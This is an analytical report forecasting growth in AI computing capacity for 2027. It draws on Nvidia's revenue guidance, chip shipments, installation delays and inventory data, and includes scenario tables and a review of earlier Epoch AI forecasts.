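If Nvidia's customers spent the same amount but switched from H100s to B200s, they would get 70% more computing power. Switching from B200s to B300s would give them 14% less, because the higher price mostly pays for extra memory, which doesn't count towards peak speed. The TPU looks cheap partly because its price is what Google pays Broadcom, without the margin that Nvidia adds.

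A forecast based on Nvidia's revenue misses a growing part of the supply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 25% of the new computing power sold, if sales grew at the newer rate.

Over several years, price and performance changes average out enough that multiplying growth in spending by growth in computing power per dollar roughly gives the growth in computing power sold. Spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, and computing power per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 1.70 by 1.49 gives 2.5, which matches the estimated annual growth in sales of new computing power. But *Trends in AI* notes that the gains come in spurts. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as customers moved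 to Blackwell. The slower growth of mid-2026 may likewise be a lull before Vera Rubin, which Nvidia had not begun to sell by the end of July.

Spending by AI developers is also an unreliable measure of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Rents for some chips more than doubled during 2026, so a developer renting at short notice could spend twice as much and get no more computing power.

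H100 equivalents can also be misleading because they probably understate how fast capacity for reinforcement learning is growing. Epoch AI reported in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Its measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and the links between chips, and reinforcement learning involves much of the same work as running agents.

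### Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028

In August, Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for fiscal 2028, its first forecast for a full year ahead. The forecast implied about $100 billion more revenue than analysts expected, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026). Kress raised it to 75% on 17 November, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). She repeated the 75% forecast on 1 December, shortly after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive, and said demand still exceeded supply despite the new export controls (*Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, EconoTimes, 2026).

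Between August and November, the revenue forecast rose 9%, from about $680 billion to $742 billion. Part of the increase came from raising forecast growth from 70% to 75%, and the rest came from a higher forecast for fiscal 2027, the year from which that growth was measured.

Nvidia's forecast for the 14-week quarter ending in January works out at $9.3 billion a week, only 4% more than in the previous quarter (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). From that rate, revenue would have to grow about 18% every quarter to total $742 billion in fiscal 2028. That total is plausible because revenue grew 20% in the October quarter and Nvidia's quarterly forecasts are often cautious.

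### Three scenarios for 2027

The scenarios start with 50 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2026, of which 10 million were sold in the last quarter and are not yet running. They treat Nvidia's fiscal 2028 as calendar 2027 and assume that other chip makers grow at the same rate. In the first two scenarios, a dollar buys 30% more computing power than in 2026. This gain is smaller than the recent average because memory is expensive and Nvidia plans to raise prices.

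| Scenario | Sold by end of 2027 | Running at end of 2027 | Growth in running capacity | Growth in largest run at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia meets its forecast | 118 million | 96 million | 2.4-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Same sales, but installation takes six months | 118 million | 77 million | 1.9-fold | 2.7-fold |
| New supply stops | 50 million | 50 million | 1.25-fold | 1.75-fold |

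The last column assumes that the largest run uses the same share of running chips as before and lasts 1.4 times as long.

If Nvidia meets its forecast, sales of new computing power will grow 2.3-fold, slightly less than the recent trend. Lower prices wouldn't add much to running capacity, because many of the extra chips would arrive late in the year and not be running by the end of it. Running capacity would grow 2.2-fold if a dollar bought no more computing power than in 2026, and 2.5-fold if it bought 49% more.

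Doubling the installation time from three months to six would leave 19 million fewer H100 equivalents running at the end of 2027. Every maker would still sell just as many chips, so the delay would not be visible in Nvidia's revenue. If the delay then stayed at six months, running capacity would go back to growing as fast as sales, but it would remain three months behind where it would have been.

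If new supply stopped, the chips already sold would keep running capacity growing for only about three months. Nvidia could add more chips by completing unfinished products. Its finished goods and work in process came to 77 days of sales in July. A similar stock at the end of 2026 would add about 5 million H100 equivalents, assuming no parts were missing, and raise growth in running capacity from 1.25-fold to almost 1.4-fold. That would still be a much smaller increase than in any recent year.

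The largest training run grows less than fivefold in every scenario unless developers devote a larger share of the world's chips to it. They would need to raise that share 1.5-fold if Nvidia meets its forecast, and nearly threefold if supply stops. A single developer could achieve either increase by outbidding other customers or postponing other research, but it could not do so year after year.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

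*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) found that the computing power of the leading systems was doubling every nine months, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing 1.6-fold a year. The largest site at the time had about 200,000 H100 equivalents. On that trend, the record would have been just under 1 million by early November 2026, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The comparison is slightly inexact because the paper measured 16-bit speed.

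The forecast for the world's total stock was too high. The stock grew 2.6-fold in the past year, just below the 90% range around the 3.3-fold trend. The largest sites grew faster than expected even though the total grew more slowly, so slower chip sales don't necessarily mean smaller training runs.

Forecasts of individual sites are also easier to check in advance. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so the largest sites of 2028 should already be under construction. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the computing capacity of the largest site will have doubled only about every 11 months from November 2026.

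Forecasters disagree about what will slow growth. *AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI wrote for Google DeepMind in 2025, concluded that the industry could probably overcome each of the limits on computing hardware, power and data by 2030. Power shortages have since delayed the use of many chips without stopping overall growth, which is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't yet test it.

Nvidia sees supply, especially of memory, as the limiting factor, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also attributed limits on production in 2025 to packaging and memory. Even so, Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter was 7% above its forecast.

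Epoch AI treated money as the main limit in its May 2026 forecast. It expected total computing power to grow about threefold in 2026, with a range of two- to threefold, which includes the recent 2.6-fold growth. It also warned that this rate could not last long, because yearly spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by five large cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Amazon's negative free cash flow fits that projection, though these companies can borrow. Their customers were still signing contracts. Kress put the cloud industry's backlog at $2.5 trillion in November, up from $2 trillion three months earlier (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026)).

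In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace for only one or two years before running short of computing power. Epoch AI thought that progress in AI capabilities could soon slow as a result. Epoch AI's capabilities index has instead risen steadily, by 14 points a year since September 2024. Developers don't publish enough about reinforcement learning to show whether its growth slowed and other improvements made up for it.

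### When inventories should change a forecast

Most inventory news is too small to affect a forecast. A forecast should change if a stock equals at least a month or so of growth, or if it suggests that future sales will grow at a different rate.

| Change | How to revise the forecast |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's finished goods rise for two quarters with no product launch | Lower the growth of chip sales |
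| Raw materials rise but work in process does not | Leave it unchanged, since the parts may be waiting for others |
| Work in process rises before a product launch | Raise sales for the next quarter, but not long-term growth |
| The average installation delay grows by a month | Lower running capacity by about 7%, but leave sales unchanged |
| The average delay shrinks by a month | Raise running capacity by about 8%, once |
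| Powered and tested machines have no customers | Lower chip sales one to two years ahead |
| Nvidia cancels orders for parts or writes them down | Lower the growth of chip sales |

A chip surplus can initially raise the forecast for the largest training run while lowering the forecast for chip sales. If a cloud company has 100,000 well-connected accelerators without customers, a developer can rent them cheaply and train a bigger model than it had planned. But the surplus lowers the forecast for later models, because the cloud company will order fewer chips for the following year.

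Nvidia's growing supply commitments are a reason to raise the forecast only if Nvidia is buying more parts, rather than paying more for the same ones. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to new factory capacity, such as Kinsus's expanding substrate plant, than to the dollar total of the commitments.

In early December 2026, forecasters lacked one of the most useful figures, the split of Nvidia's inventory by stage of production, because Nvidia had delayed the full quarterly filing that normally includes it. Kress said on 1 December that the filing was nearly complete. Until it appears, forecasters have to rely on the July split, which predates the fall in rents and almost all of Vera Rubin's sales.
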